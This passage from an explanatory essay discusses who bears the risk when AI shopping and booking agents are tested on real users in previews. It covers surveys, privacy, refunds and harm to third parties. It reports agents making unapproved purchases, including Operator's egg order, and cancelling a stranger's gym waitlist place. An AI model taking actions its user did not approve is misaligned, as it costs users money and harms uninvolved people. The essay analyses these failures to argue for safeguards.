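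Surveys mostly show what people expect to do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) cites PYMNTS research in which 62% of American consumers expected to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years. Karen Webster, PYMNTS's chief executive, interprets this mainly as interest in faster browsing, and compares letting an agent choose and pay to handing a stranger all your keys. The Uber figures given earlier suggest that actual use was still tiny that autumn. Many of the 62% may be happy to let an agent compare prices but not spend their money.

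### Who carries the risk of a preview

The argument for learning from use is strong when the alternative is releasing the agent to everyone at once. In the first example, the agent made an unapproved purchase for each of five people in the preview, and fixing the cause could spare almost 2,800 others. Testing on copied websites and with paid testers would reveal some of the same failures, but it can't reproduce every shop, inbox and vaguely worded request.

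However, the five people bear the losses, while the benefit goes mostly to the developer and its later customers. Geoffrey Fowler's $31.43 egg order helped OpenAI find a problem with Operator's confirmations, and access to Operator cost $200 a month. Calling a release experimental warns users, but it doesn't make them better at catching mistakes. Meta tells Muse's users that they "stay in control" and should review its output, but reviewing is hard when an agent works in the background.

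Learning from users also reduces their privacy. Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to improve its AI unless they turn the setting off. It doesn't use interactions that contain private messages, such as emails, to develop its models. This limit is welcome, but it prevents Meta from improving the models directly from some of the agent's most sensitive work, so Meta will have to rely more on artificial tests or users' reports.

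The developer can remove much of the unfairness to users by refunding what they lose to the agent's errors. Five unapproved purchases of $200 would cost it $1,000, which is very little for information that could prevent 2,800 more. If the developer can't afford to refund its preview users' losses, it has given the agent access to too much money.

Refunds don't help people who never agreed to take part. The person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list hadn't signed up for OpenClaw, and a restaurant that holds a table for a mistaken booking may turn away other diners. Early previews should exclude actions that could seriously harm someone other than the user, such as cancelling other people's bookings or sending messages to strangers. The developer can test these actions on copied sites, with volunteers acting as both the users and the people affected, and add them to the preview once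 the agent has met its minimum results in those tests.
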